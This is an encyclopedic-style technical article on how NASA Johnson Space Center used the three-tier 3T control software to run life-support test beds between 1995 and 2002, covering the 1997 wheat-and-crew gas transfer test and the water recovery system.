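# Autonomous control of NASA Johnson Space Center life-support test beds with the 3T architecture

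## The life-support tests and the people who ran them

3T is a program that controls machines through three layers running at the same time: one drives the devices, one chooses procedures and one plans ahead. Its developers designed it for robots. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery write in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* that these robots never ran for more than a few hours at a stretch. Between 1995 and 2002, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, Texas, used 3T on experimental life-support equipment, which has to run day and night for months. In 1997 it moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between a sealed habitat with four people in it and a chamber full of wheat. In 2001 and 2002 it ran a system that turned waste water back into drinking water.

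### Recovering air and water

A crew that brings all its air and water from Earth must carry more for each extra day away. The alternative is regenerative life support, which Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues define in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* as removing the waste that living things produce, such as carbon dioxide and dirty water, and recovering oxygen and drinkable water from it. The idea is much older than 3T. In *Isolation*, a NASA book on the Houston chamber tests, Lane, Sauer and Feeback trace it to experiments in the 1950s that used algae to regenerate oxygen.

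Some of the recovery is chemical. Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005), in *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, describe one arrangement for a lunar habitat. Beds of molecular sieve take carbon dioxide out of the cabin air, and a Sabatier reactor combines it with hydrogen over a catalyst:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

An electric current then splits water into oxygen for the crew and hydrogen for the reactor. The habitat vents the methane, which carries away half the hydrogen, so the recycling is never complete. The other method is biological. Plants under lamps take up carbon dioxide and give off oxygen, and bacteria break down the organic matter and ammonia in waste water. The Houston tests combined both methods.

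Either kind of equipment needs constant control, partly because everything draws on the same stores. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso use oxygen as an example in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*. People breathe it, an incinerator for solid waste uses it far faster than they do, and plant roots and the bacteria that clean the water need it dissolved in their water. The supply depends on which crop is growing, how old it is and how much light it gets. The concentration in the habitat has to stay within a narrow band, since too much oxygen is a fire hazard and too little harms the crew. A setpoint is the value a controller is set to maintain, like the temperature on a thermostat. In a space as large as a habitat, lowering the oxygen setpoint slightly frees a useful quantity of gas to store for other uses, so choosing the setpoint is also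 a decision about resources.

The equipment is also slow. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues write in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that life-support systems respond indirectly and non-linearly to commands, with effects that play out over long periods. Wheat takes 60 to 80 days to grow, so a planting decision affects the oxygen supply for two months. In *The Environmental Control and Life Support System Advanced Automation Project Phase 1*, a separate study at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Dewberry considered this slowness an advantage because it gives software time to reason about a strategy and catch faults early. That is true of most faults, but a sudden danger to the crew still needs a fast response, such as an automatic shutdown, which stops equipment when a reading leaves its safe range. In the water test, high pressure in one of the tubes that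 housed bacteria made the program stop that tube's water and air pumps and issue a warning.

Parts of the system are alive, and Schreckenghost and colleagues found this biological equipment more sensitive to its surroundings than the chemical equipment and more likely to behave unexpectedly. Microbes clogged the water processor, and wheat crops failed when they ran short of nutrients.

### People at consoles

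Before 3T, test engineers did most of this work by hand from a control-room console, watching the readings and commanding the equipment. Kortenkamp and colleagues write that the conventional control software of the time required "eyes-on" vigilance and frequent manual adjustment of low-level settings.

Sources give different figures for how many hours a day this took. Dorais and colleagues report at least 16 hours at the workstation, and Schreckenghost and colleagues report two eight-hour shifts, which also total 16 hours. Bonasso and colleagues describe three eight-hour shifts and a 24-hour watch in all the tests before the water recovery test. The larger figure may cover everyone who kept watch over a facility, and the smaller one only the hours at a particular console. In the 1997 test, the control room was staffed around the clock, although the gas transfer console needed far less attention.

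The people inside the chambers worked long hours too. Ming, Hurlbert and colleagues report in *Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project, Phase II* that during a 30-day test in 1996, the crew worked nearly round the clock on several occasions in the first two weeks to fix system problems. Packham, who commanded the 91-day test, recalls in *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project* failures at all hours that got people out of bed, and a personal workday of almost 20 hours. Much of this was repair work, which control software does not do, but it is still relevant to the case for automation because a crew busy with repairs has little time to watch consoles.

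A crew on Mars would have less help. Dorais and colleagues cite a NASA timetable for 600 days on the surface that gives each of eight crew members a total of one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. In the 1997 test, the four crew members each spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though engineers outside supported them and they had only a small part of the equipment that a Mars base would need. Sharing sixteen console hours a day among four people would add four hours each. Staff on Earth could not simply take over the console, because a radio signal can take 40 minutes to make the round trip.

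The 3T developers therefore wanted to move people to supervisory monitoring: checking on an automatic system from time to time and acting only when it needs them. They did not expect the software to cope with everything, and so they also designed for adjustable autonomy. Many automatic systems offer a choice between automatic and manual. With adjustable autonomy, the share of control that the software holds can change by degrees while the system runs, and a person, another system or the software itself can make the change. Dorais and colleagues list four things that can vary:

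- how complex a command the software can carry out
- how many subsystems it controls
- when it may override a person
- how long it runs on its own

An engineer might, for instance, take over the flow of carbon dioxide for an afternoon and leave oxygen to the software.

### Four tests between 1995 and 2002

The crewed tests belonged to a NASA programme that began as the Early Human Testing Initiative and became the Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project. *The Lunar Mars Life Support Test Project* (Barta, 2016) lists four crewed tests, lasting 15, 30, 60 and 91 days. The 3T developers report that their software had a role in the first and last. The 30-day and 60-day tests, in 1996 and early 1997, were trials of chemical and physical equipment without plants. The 3T team later moved on to uncrewed tests of water recovery.

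| Test | People inside | Length and dates | Other versions in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat and one person | 1 | 15 days, summer 1995 | None |
| Wheat and four people | 4 | 91 days, fall 1997 | 90 days |
| Biological water processor | 0 | 450 days, from summer 1999 | 1998–1999; 12 months |
| Water recovery system | 0 | In stages, April 2000 to April 2002 | 12 months; 16 months; two years |

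The 1995 test was meant to find out whether a wheat crop could keep one person's air breathable. The sealed facility had a cabin of 19.2 cubic metres and a growth chamber of 27 cubic metres, which held 11.2 square metres of wheat, about 22,000 plants by Packham's count. *Control of Air Revitalization Using Plants* (Edeen, Dominick and colleagues, 1996) reports that the wheat was planted on July 24 and that the test subject entered on day 17 of its growth and stayed for 15 days, 1 hour and 20 minutes. The planners chose this timing because, from a predicted growth curve, they expected the crop to take up more carbon dioxide over those 15 days than one person breathes out.

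Barta reports that the team tried three ways of balancing the gases in turn. For the first six days, the lamps ran at full strength and the wheat took up more carbon dioxide than the person exhaled, so the cabin needed injections of carbon dioxide to stay at its setpoint and a scrubber to remove surplus oxygen. On days 7 to 12, continuously adjusting the lamps slowed photosynthesis until the wheat took up only as much carbon dioxide as the person exhaled. For the last three days, the lamps stayed at an intermediate level with no automatic control, and the person's supply of carbon dioxide limited photosynthesis without anyone intervening.

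All three methods kept the test subject supplied, but the oxygen in the cabin slowly fell under the second and third. Matching the plants to the person's carbon dioxide did not also balance the oxygen, so a much longer stay would have required some correction. Edeen and colleagues found no harm to the person or the plants from trace contaminants, except that ethylene from the wheat appeared to prevent pollination. This matters mainly if the crew needs the wheat for food as well as air.

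3T played a small part in the 1995 test, monitoring the wheat's climate and nutrient supply and issuing cautions and warnings. The test gave the developers their first experience with life support. It is good evidence that a crop can support a person, but it provides little evidence about whether 3T could be trusted with control.

That test came in 1997. Wheat renewed the air for one of the four crew members and chemical equipment did so for the other three, while 3T managed the transfer of gases. *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration* (1998) describes the test as the first in the US space programme to combine biological and chemical recovery of air, water and solid waste. The papers differ on whether it lasted 90 or 91 days, and *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III 90-day Test* (1998) gives 91 in its abstract. More than two weeks of the 91 days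 passed without 3T running. Schreckenghost and colleagues date its operation from October 6 to December 19, which is 75 days counting both ends, while Dorais and colleagues say 73.

Published accounts differ on when the water processor ran. The processor used bacteria to clean waste water, and 3T's two lower layers controlled it. Bonasso and colleagues put the 450-day run in the summer of 1999, Biswas and colleagues put it in 1998 and 1999, and Schreckenghost and colleagues give 12 months, in an account that starts in 1999. Bonasso is an author of all three papers. A 450-day run that began in the summer of 1999 would have lasted until at least late summer 2000, but a biological processor was already starting up as part of the larger water recovery system in April 2000. Two processors may have run side by side, or the earlier dates may be right. There is little doubt that the run lasted a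 year or more.

The durations given for the water recovery system differ mostly because they are counted from different starting points. The first two of its four subsystems started in April 2000 and the other two in December. The formal test began in January 2001 and restarted in March, after the team shrank some filter beds that were lasting too long for the schedule. The test ended on December 25, 2001, but the system kept running until April 15, 2002 for a study of antibiotics. Counting from April 2000 gives two years, from January 2001 about sixteen months, and from the restart roughly twelve months.

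### Hardware staff, software staff and crew

The life-support hardware belonged to Johnson's Crew and Thermal Systems Division, which develops regenerative equipment and ran the tests. The software came from the centre's robotics division and its contractors at TRACLabs, the Texas Robotics and Automation Center, then part of the company Metrica. In 1995 and 1997 the software team had to connect 3T to existing hardware and programs. From 1999 it helped design the water systems from the start and had some influence on the choice of parts.

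Bonasso and colleagues recount a meeting in the winter of 1999 at which a control engineer objected to a pump that gave no feedback on its speed. The software would have to infer from pressure readings whether the pump had responded, three to five minutes after each command. The pump that the engineer preferred could not work at the required pressures, and another was too expensive. The manager of the water system asked the microbiologists and chemical engineers whether they could accept the delay. They said they could, and the manager chose the pump without feedback.

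Most of the evidence about how well 3T worked comes from the people who built it. Accounts from the hardware staff and the crew provide an independent check on what the tests involved, and sometimes correct details in the developers' accounts. For instance, Bonasso and colleagues say the 1997 habitat was thirty feet across, but Packham, who lived in it, says it was six metres, or about twenty feet. But the figures for hours of labour saved and the share of time the software ran come only from the developers.

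Three groups of people worked with the equipment from day to day. The crew, in the tests that had one, were volunteers. Most were scientists and engineers, and none were astronauts. In the longer tests, the crew consisted of a commander, two life-support specialists and someone to coordinate the scientific work. They lived on the recycled air and water and repaired whatever broke inside the chamber, talking directly to the specialists outside. Test engineers were responsible for the life-support hardware and staffed the control room. Control engineers were responsible for 3T. At first they built displays and commands for the test engineers to use, but during the water test they also used the software themselves when they took turns checking on the running system.

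## Writing the control software in three layers

The control engineers had already used 3T on several robots when they began work on life support in 1995. They kept its three tiers and most of its general tools. For each test they wrote new routines to work the pumps and valves, and new procedures that used those routines. In 1997 they also wrote descriptions of tasks, such as planting and waste burning, for the planner.

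### A design from robotics

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) traces the design to a dispute among robot builders in the 1980s. Control programs of the time usually fed sensor readings into a model of the world, used the model to work out a complete plan, and then carried out the plan with a simple mechanism. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step turned out badly, the robot continued with the remaining steps even though they no longer fitted the situation.

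In 1986 Rodney Brooks introduced an alternative that used no plans. Simple behaviours connected sensors to motors almost directly, and more complex behaviours could override them. Robots built this way moved fast and avoided obstacles well. But Gat found no record that the most impressive of them, which fetched soda cans, ever completed the whole job without a fault.

Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently arrived at a compromise. They kept both the fast reactions and the slow planner, and between them they put a third component that chose which reactions should be active. Gat belonged to one of these groups and Bonasso to another. Gat credits the earliest description of the arrangement to James Firby's 1989 thesis. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) had already proposed the thesis's main idea, the reactive action package, or RAP.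 A RAP is a unit that pursues one goal while the machine is running, in competition with many others. Bonasso's group later adopted RAPs for its middle layer, and the RAP-based design became known as 3T.

*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting architecture and the robots that used it. One robot searched a laboratory for people in shirts of a given colour and tried to recognise their faces. Another picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials. Both used only the lower two tiers.

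Gat justifies the three layers by what each has to remember. Stored information can stop matching the world, so the bottom layer should keep as little of it as possible. The middle layer keeps a record of what has happened, and the top layer makes predictions. Gat says these guidelines come from experience with robots and have no deeper theoretical basis. He also notes that "fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If they change slowly enough, a planner could run inside the basic control loop.

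Since most life-support equipment responds slowly, speed is a weaker reason for using tiers in the Houston tests than it was for robots. A better reason is that the tiers kept details of individual devices out of the procedures and details of procedures out of the plans.

### Skills

A skill is a small routine that can reach or hold one state if the circumstances are right. In the 1997 account by Bonasso and colleagues, each skill has a specification of its inputs and outputs, a calculation that it repeats while it is on, and short routines that run when the system starts and when the sequencer enables or disables the skill. Because all skills take the same form, the output of one can be the input of another, and the sequencer can enable them in any combination.

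A single action in a procedure may therefore switch on several skills that work together. The same sensor reading can also mean different things at different times. An abstract in AAAI's *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995) gives the example of a robot whose forward sensor detects something close by, which might be an obstacle to avoid or the ticket counter the robot is trying to reach.

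For the water recovery system, the control engineers wrote the skills in the programming language C and grouped them by subsystem. Each of the four subsystems had its own skill manager, running on its own processor. Bonasso and colleagues published part of the specification for the reverse osmosis unit, which pushes water at high pressure through membranes that hold back salts. The specification has four types of skill:

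| Skill | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| RO | Device | Reads all the sensors for the other skills, sends commands to pumps and valves, and broadcasts the readings at a set interval |
| valve_position | Query | Reports the present position of a valve |
| valve_at | Event | Waits until a valve reaches a given position, then reports |
| turn_valve | Block (an action) | Sets the signals that move a valve to a given position |

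A query returns an answer immediately, while an event may take seconds or minutes to report. The sequencer can therefore start an action and do other work until the event skill reports.

### The sequencer

The sequencer is an interpreter for RAPs. It works from a library of them, an agenda of tasks and a memory of the equipment's current state. When a task comes up on the agenda, the interpreter finds the matching RAP and breaks the task into smaller ones, which may have RAPs of their own. This continues until it reaches primitive actions, which it can pass to a skill manager.

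Most RAPs contain a success test and one or more methods. The success test defines when the task is done. Each method is a way of doing the task, with a context clause that specifies when the method applies. In a robot example from 1997, the task is to attach to the hull of a spacecraft. The robot approaches the hull, then uses a magnet if the hull contains iron or a gripper if it doesn't. The task succeeds when the robot has docked.

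RAPs can also repeat an action until something happens. A conventional planner cannot easily handle this kind of repetition, because it shows that a goal is achievable by working through every state between the start and the end. For an instruction like "keep pumping until the tank is full", nobody knows in advance how many steps that will take. *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1994) gives the example of a robot that pounds a locked door with a sledgehammer until the door is no longer closed. The planner needs only a task called "open the door", and the sequencer handles the repeated pounding.

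The sequencer does not search for new solutions, so if the library has no suitable method, it can only report failure. It also cannot predict how a choice made now will affect supplies next week.

### The planner

The top tier does that kind of reasoning, using a planner called the Adversarial Planner (AP). The MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, designed AP for situations in which an opponent might interfere with a plan. In robotics, the "opponent" could be a person who happens to close a door that the robot needs open. AP can look for such problems beforehand and add a step to prevent them, such as posting a notice on the door.

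AP is a hierarchical planner that breaks goals into subgoals until it reaches tasks the sequencer can handle. For each task, the planner stores the conditions that must hold beforehand, any limits on who or what can do the work, and the intended effects. It compares these effects with the success tests in the sequencer's RAP library and selects a RAP whose test matches, so a task counts as done under the same conditions in both tiers.

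Leon, Kortenkamp and Schreckenghost, in *A Planning, Scheduling and Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, describe a hypothetical case. The crew of a habitat wants to plant wheat, lettuce and tomatoes, harvest soybeans and potatoes, and have its robots and food processor serviced. AP works out the tasks for each goal and lists the people or machines that could do them. It also finds that someone must retrieve a tray of soybeans before anyone can plant the lettuce seed. It orders tasks only where the sequence matters. In the proposed design, a separate scheduler then sets exact times and decides who does what.

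After making a plan, AP monitors the results as the plan runs, skips steps that events have made unnecessary, and checks whether later steps are still possible. This can reveal a coming failure before the sequencer reaches that step. When a step fails, AP removes as few steps as it can, on the assumption that most of the plan is still sound, and inserts others that reach the same subgoal. This takes less computation than replanning from the beginning.

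Planning quickly becomes harder as the number of possible steps grows, so AP depends on the sequencer to keep that number small. Because the sequencer has a RAP for each routine job, one planner task can represent a family of detailed sequences.

### From a goal to a pump and back

Schreckenghost and colleagues write that a person gives the planner a goal, and the planner produces a list of tasks ordered in time. When a task is due, the planner places it on the sequencer's agenda, and the sequencer breaks it down into primitive actions.

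To start the feed pump of the reverse osmosis unit, for example, the sequencer sends the skill manager the name of a skill and a pump speed. The skill manager enables the skill, and the device skill sends the command through an electronic board to the pump.

The reply begins with a voltage from a sensor. A converter turns the voltage into a whole number, or count, and the device skill turns the count into a pressure or a speed with a linear equation:

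reading = a × count + b

The engineers found *a* and *b* by calibrating each instrument, and had to recalibrate it when it drifted. An event skill compares the reading with the required value. When they match, it notifies the sequencer, which records the fact in its memory and goes on to the next step. Once the success test of the whole RAP is true, the planner marks its task as complete.

In the water recovery test, engineers mostly took the planner's place and started the high-level procedures themselves. The lower tiers worked the same way whether a task came from a person or from AP.

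Very little information has to pass between the tiers, so they can run on separate computers. Skills exchange large amounts of data with one another, but the sequencer mostly enables or disables them and receives notice of events. In the water laboratory, the skill managers ran in a rack of processors and the sequencer ran on a workstation, and they communicated by messages.

The developers still had to decide where each piece of work belonged. In their 1997 paper, Bonasso and colleagues suggest first considering how fast it must run. Skills repeat their calculations every few thousandths of a second, the sequencer works in tenths of a second, and the planner takes seconds or tens of seconds. A fast control loop should therefore be a skill. Anything people might want to change while the system is running belongs in a higher layer, because engineers have to recompile a skill but can edit a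 RAP in place. A skill that has many ways of handling different situations is better split into several skills, with a RAP to choose among them. If a RAP starts to allocate resources or look ahead, that work probably belongs in the planner.

### Turning a valve

Bonasso and colleagues published code for the reverse osmosis unit that shows one action in detail. The unit had a process valve with positions called primary, secondary, purge and off. A second valve, the selector, could send the cleaned water to the post-processing system, a tank or reject, or could be off.

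Three signal lines report the position of each valve. If exactly one line is high, it identifies the position. If all three are low, the valve is off, and any other pattern counts as unknown. Three more lines carry the commands. The turn_valve skill moves a valve by setting one of these lines high and the others low, and switches it off by setting all three low.

The RAP for turning a valve takes the name of the subsystem, the valve, the desired position and a time limit. If the task is to turn the process valve to purge, it works as follows:

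1. The sequencer uses the valve_position query to apply the success test. If the valve is already at purge, the task is done and the sequencer sends no command.
2. If the valve is anywhere else, the sequencer enables turn_valve, which sets the command lines.
3. The sequencer also activates the valve_at event and suspends this procedure until it gets a reply. Other procedures continue.
4. The valve takes three or four seconds to turn. When the signal lines show that it has reached purge, the event reports the result, and the sequencer disables the turn_valve skill.
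5. If the time limit passes first, the sequencer ends the attempt, and the procedure that asked for the valve has to deal with the failure.

According to Kortenkamp and colleagues, an action can also end because the planner has changed its plan.

The success test at the start saves a few seconds, but more importantly, it makes the procedure safe to repeat. If an engineer has already turned the valve by hand, or an earlier attempt moved it before something else went wrong, the sequencer can run the whole procedure again and skip whatever is already done. With a simple list of commands, someone would have to work out where to resume.

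The test relies entirely on the three signal lines. If a fault held the purge line high and the others low, the sequencer would register the valve as being at purge, even if it was elsewhere, and take no action. The engineers could reduce this risk by comparing different kinds of evidence. For example, the post-processing system used its inlet pressure to detect arriving water, but also checked the pumps and valves of the subsystems that supplied it.

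### Purging the reverse osmosis unit

A larger RAP uses the turn-valve procedure to start each phase of the reverse osmosis unit's cycle. As the unit works, the salts it rejects build up in the circulating water. The purge phase sends this brine to the air evaporation system, which recovers more water from it.

Bonasso and colleagues give one of the RAP's several methods. The method's context clause requires the requested phase to be purge and the selector to be sending water to the post-processing system. The clause also looks up the feed pump's normal speed and the usual time limit. The method has five steps. It starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump and turns the selector to reject, which relieves the pressure downstream. It turns the process valve to purge only after that, and then turns the selector to the tank.

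Three of the five steps call the turn-valve RAP, each with its own success test and time limit. The method contains no instructions for a stuck valve, because the procedure below it detects that problem.

The context clause also shows that a RAP can handle only the situations its programmers wrote methods for. If an attempt stopped after the third step, with the selector at reject, this method would no longer apply, because the selector would not be sending water to the post-processing system. The sequencer would need a second method written for that situation.

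### Cognizant failure

Bonasso and colleagues attribute much of 3T's ability to run unattended to a principle called cognizant failure. Gat argues that no one can write routines that never fail on a real robot, so programmers should write routines that always detect their own failures. Another part of the system can then respond.

Each tier of 3T applies the principle differently. When a skill manager cannot reach or keep a required state, it notifies the sequencer. The sequencer tries other methods and, if none works, puts the equipment into a safe state. The planner can then look for a new plan that accounts for the failure.

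The developers tested this in a simulation of a robot maintaining a space station, in which users could introduce faults while the robot worked. When an attachment point failed, the RAP picked another from a list. The planner then adjusted the later tasks and sometimes left out a move because the new position also suited the next job. After more serious faults, the planner cancelled all the work at one site, and after enough of them it abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

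A safe state is harder to define for life support than for a robot that can return to its dock. Switching everything off protects a heater, but it would eventually kill the water processor's bacteria, which need circulating water.

Cognizant failure covers only failures that someone foresaw. Similarly, Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998) report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* that the 1997 software handled normal operation and expected anomalies and left novel situations to the crew. The programmers had to foresee the symptom and supply a response, but they did not have to foresee every cause. For example, the time limit on the valve procedure works equally well for a burnt-out motor, a broken wire or a jammed valve, because in each case the valve fails to report the right position.

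Some failures had symptoms that no tier could detect. In the water recovery test, faulty network data occasionally stopped the sequencer. At first the skill managers could not detect that it had stopped, so they left the pumps and valves at their last settings. 3T also could not guarantee how quickly it would detect a problem. According to the 1997 paper by Bonasso and colleagues, developers could request a rate for a skill but could not enforce it, although none of the robot projects had needed such a guarantee.

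### Building the water recovery software

The control engineers began writing software for the water recovery system before the hardware existed. Part of the team wrote RAPs for each subsystem and tested them with "virtual skills", stand-ins that operated a simple simulation of the expected equipment. They could run the simulation on a laptop, show it to the water engineers and revise the procedures in response to their comments. This stage mainly produced a list of the skills each subsystem would need.

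As the hardware designs settled, another part of the team used those lists to write the real skills in C and tested them on its own basic simulations. The two groups could work in parallel because both knew from the skill specification what would pass between the tiers.

When a subsystem arrived, the engineers checked its data channels one by one and then switched individual skills on and off from a test display. They had the low-level control working within two weeks of each installation. They then added the RAPs, which they had already tested in simulation. Each subsystem took roughly a month and the final integration two weeks, for a total of about four and a half months.

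Earlier work with robots had given the team some reason to expect this to work. After the space-station simulation, two people moved the planner and RAPs to a real two-armed robot. Within two weeks they could command the arms from RAPs, and within a month the robot was replacing parts under the planner's direction. The skills had to connect to different software, but the upper tiers hardly changed.

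Simulation is a weaker test of life-support software because so much depends on how water, air and microbes behave over time. Malin, Flores and colleagues (2002) described a more detailed simulator in *Using CONFIG for Simulation of Operation of Water Recovery Subsystems*. It modelled continuously changing pressures and flows, along with sudden events such as a change in equipment configuration. Its model of a biological water system could exchange commands and readings with the control software. But a model can only produce faults that its builders know how to represent.

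The division into subsystems also helped with the schedule. The microbes in the water processor needed one to two months to form working colonies, and the rest of the equipment was still under construction. The control engineers suggested starting with the water processor and the reverse osmosis unit and sending their output to the drain. They could add the other two subsystems later without redesigning the software.

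Slow devices changed how the engineers wrote procedures. Robot procedures usually switch on a skill, wait for an event and continue. That pattern suited a valve that turned in a few seconds, but the oxygen concentrator in the post-processing system needed a minute and a half to start and several minutes to stop. The heaters in the air evaporation system took five minutes to warm the air and ten or more to cool down. The engineers therefore wrote procedures that started a device and set up separate monitors to check on it. Time limits remained a difficulty because ageing devices took several seconds longer to start than when new, so a reported failure often meant only that the device had become slower.

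Connecting the subsystems took more work on the RAPs than controlling each one alone. The air evaporation system had a pump that moved condensed water out of a tank. The RAP for this pump needed two methods when the subsystem ran by itself. Once it had to work with the other three subsystems, the engineers rewrote both methods and added five more, because the right action now also depended on what the other subsystems were doing. Biswas and colleagues later reported a similar difficulty with the bottom tier in a design study for a lunar habitat. They found it hard to write skill managers that allowed for all the interactions between air, water and power systems while using resources efficiently, and turned to controllers that use a mathematical model of the equipment as it runs.

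## Moving oxygen and carbon dioxide in the 91-day crewed test

3T first controlled life-support hardware in the 91-day test of 1997, the only one of the four tests to make extensive use of its planner. The software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, the wheat and a waste incinerator. Its developers called it Interchamber Monitoring and Control (IMC) in early papers and product gas transfer (PGT) in later ones.

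### Two chambers, an airlock and an incinerator

The crew lived in a converted vacuum chamber 6.1 metres across and 8.4 metres high, with three floors. The wheat grew in a separate sealed chamber. In the 1995 test, a ventilation system had passed air back and forth between the person and the plants. Lane and colleagues report that in 1997, equipment separated and concentrated the oxygen and carbon dioxide before moving them. This let the engineers keep different gas concentrations in the two chambers and store gas in tanks until they needed it.

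One set of equipment removed carbon dioxide from the habitat's air, and the wheat used part of it for photosynthesis. Another set concentrated the oxygen that the wheat gave off and returned it to the crew. Averaged over the test, the wheat exchanged about as much of both gases as one person does, and physical and chemical equipment served the other three crew members.

The incinerator burned the crew's faeces in a fluidized bed, a layer of hot particles that a stream of gas keeps in motion. The fire used oxygen from the wheat and produced carbon dioxide that the wheat could use. Kortenkamp and colleagues write that the incinerator drew its air from an airlock and vented its exhaust back into it. It did not connect directly to either chamber. The wheat chamber's airlock had been the test subject's cabin in 1995.

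Lane and colleagues say that the crew breathed 95% of the oxygen the wheat produced, but also that oxygen from the wheat fed the incinerator. The 95% may instead be the share that the equipment recovered, some of which went to the incinerator.

The habitat also had recycling equipment outside the gas transfer system. Bacteria and chemical units treated about 111 litres of waste water a day, and a small growth chamber supplied four heads of lettuce roughly every 11 days.

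### What the software did unaided

Schreckenghost and colleagues list the jobs that the software did on its own:

- removing oxygen from the wheat chamber and injecting carbon dioxide, to hold both gases at the setpoints the plants needed
- storing oxygen from the wheat and moving it to the habitat
- storing oxygen from the wheat for the incinerator
- choosing the best available source of carbon dioxide for the plants and setting up the equipment to use it
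- reconfiguring the gas system for incineration every four days, and for harvesting and replanting every 16 to 24 days

Wheat in a sealed chamber uses up the carbon dioxide and lets oxygen build up, so the first job was continuous. The other jobs involved choices, since oxygen stored for the incinerator was not available to the crew, and carbon dioxide could come from the crew, the incinerator's exhaust or a pressurized bottle. The crew was the main source, and exhaust was available only after a burn. The bottle was always available, but it added outside gas to a system meant to recycle its own.

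Lane and colleagues briefly confirm this part of the software's work in their account from the hardware side. They describe a "hierarchical control system" for handling the competition for resources, which they consider inevitable when life support includes organisms that never stop working.

Kortenkamp and colleagues considered the planner essential because the gas system needed a different configuration and control strategy for each activity, such as germination, growth, harvest and incineration. None of the developers' papers compares the planner with a fixed timetable, which might have been enough for a cycle that repeated every four days. The planner was more useful when two activities needed the same equipment, because a timetable could have kept them apart only if nothing ran late. For example, the wheat seeds germinated in the airlock, which also held incinerator exhaust that was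 hazardous to young plants.

### Four crops of different ages

Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues explain in *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* that a wheat plant's oxygen production varies by a factor of two over its life of about 90 days. If all the plants had been the same age, the crew's oxygen supply would have varied just as much and then stopped at harvest. This had not mattered in 1995, when the test's planners could choose the best 15 days of a single crop, but the 91-day test was longer than a plant's life.

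Staging the crop kept the oxygen supply close to what one person needs. The chamber always held wheat from four plantings, made about 20 days apart. As the oldest wheat declined, younger wheat was reaching its most productive age, and each harvest removed only part of the crop.

Staged planting had to start early. The first planting, on July 23, was 58 days before the crew entered on September 19. That left time for three or four plantings. The last harvest was on January 9, 1998, three weeks after the crew came out.

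People planted and harvested the crops by hand. The planner scheduled this work, reserved the airlock for germination and signalled to the sequencer when someone would be in the wheat chamber, so that the sequencer could suspend gas transfers there.

Barta and Henderson (1998) report in *Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production* that, over the 91 days, the wheat removed on average as much carbon dioxide each day as 1.1 people produce. This is compatible with Lane and colleagues' figure of one person for both gases. Some surplus carbon dioxide removal was to be expected, because in 1995 a crop matched to one person's carbon dioxide had produced slightly too little oxygen.

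Barta and Henderson also found that the nutrient solution needed closer management with staging than with a single crop. Salts recovered from waste plant matter worked as well in the solution as purchased ones, so reusing them would reduce the supplies that a distant base needs.

The harvests yielded more than 34 kilograms of grain. Split among four people over 91 days, that is about 93 grams, or roughly 320 kilocalories, per person per day, more than a tenth of an adult's diet. But Lane and colleagues put the wheat's contribution at less than 5% of the crew's calories, so the crew probably ate less than half of the grain. If the total includes the January harvest, some of the grain came too late for the crew to eat.

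These results are mainly evidence about the wheat, because the average includes more than two weeks before the gas transfer software was running, and there was no second crop under manual control for comparison. The results do show that the gas levels in the chamber were good enough for the plants to serve their purpose.

### One incineration, from the plan to the valves

The developers' accounts together give most of the sequence of an incineration, though no single paper follows one from beginning to end. In the planning paper, Schreckenghost and colleagues describe a typical four-day cycle. For two days, the wheat turned the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen, which went back to the habitat. For one day, oxygen went into a tank for the incinerator. On the remaining day, the incinerator's exhaust circulated over the wheat.

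The planner selected a control strategy but did not specify valve positions. The sequencer used that strategy as part of the context when it chose procedures. When it was time to store oxygen, the planner put that task on the sequencer's agenda. The system still had to remove excess oxygen from the wheat chamber, but now had to send it to the tank instead of the habitat. The sequencer used skills to reset the valves, and the planner could mark the task complete once sensor readings confirmed the change.

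The crew could spare the oxygen for a day because losing it would barely change the habitat's air. In the 30-day test of 1996, the equipment produced 86 kilograms of oxygen for four people, or about 0.72 kilograms per person per day, which is a little over half a cubic metre at room temperature. The habitat had a volume of about 245 cubic metres, so if the wheat's contribution stopped for a day and nothing replaced it, the oxygen concentration would fall by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The real drop would be slightly larger, since furniture and equipment took up some of the space, but still small compared with the variation in the 1996 test, when oxygen in the same chamber ranged from 20.3% to 21.4%.

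The planner changed the airlock's gas setpoints for the burn itself. The papers do not give the values, but the reason for the change is fairly clear. A fire uses oxygen quickly and produces a lot of carbon dioxide, so an airlock connected to an incinerator cannot stay at the concentrations suitable for germinating seeds. With the old setpoints, the software would have tried to correct the expected effects of the fire. No one had to stop the control software to change the setpoints.

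In Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian's *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, the developers write that their software "also managed an incinerator". 3T managed the gas going into and out of the incinerator, but a separate program controlled the burning. That program was shut down between burns, and each time a person had to start it and reconfigure the data connections before 3T could receive its readings.

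The exhaust then had to wait in the airlock. The planning paper describes a manual test for contaminants, which probably took place at this point. The planner could not move to the next activity until a person supplied the result. If the gas was contaminated, the next step was to vent it; otherwise, the wheat could use it. Venting protected the plants but lost the carbon dioxide, so the wheat would need more from the crew or the bottle.

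If the gas was safe, the sequencer set up the airlock as the carbon dioxide source, and the exhaust circulated over the wheat until the plants had removed the excess. The system could then return to its normal airlock setpoints and resume exchanging gas between the wheat and the crew.

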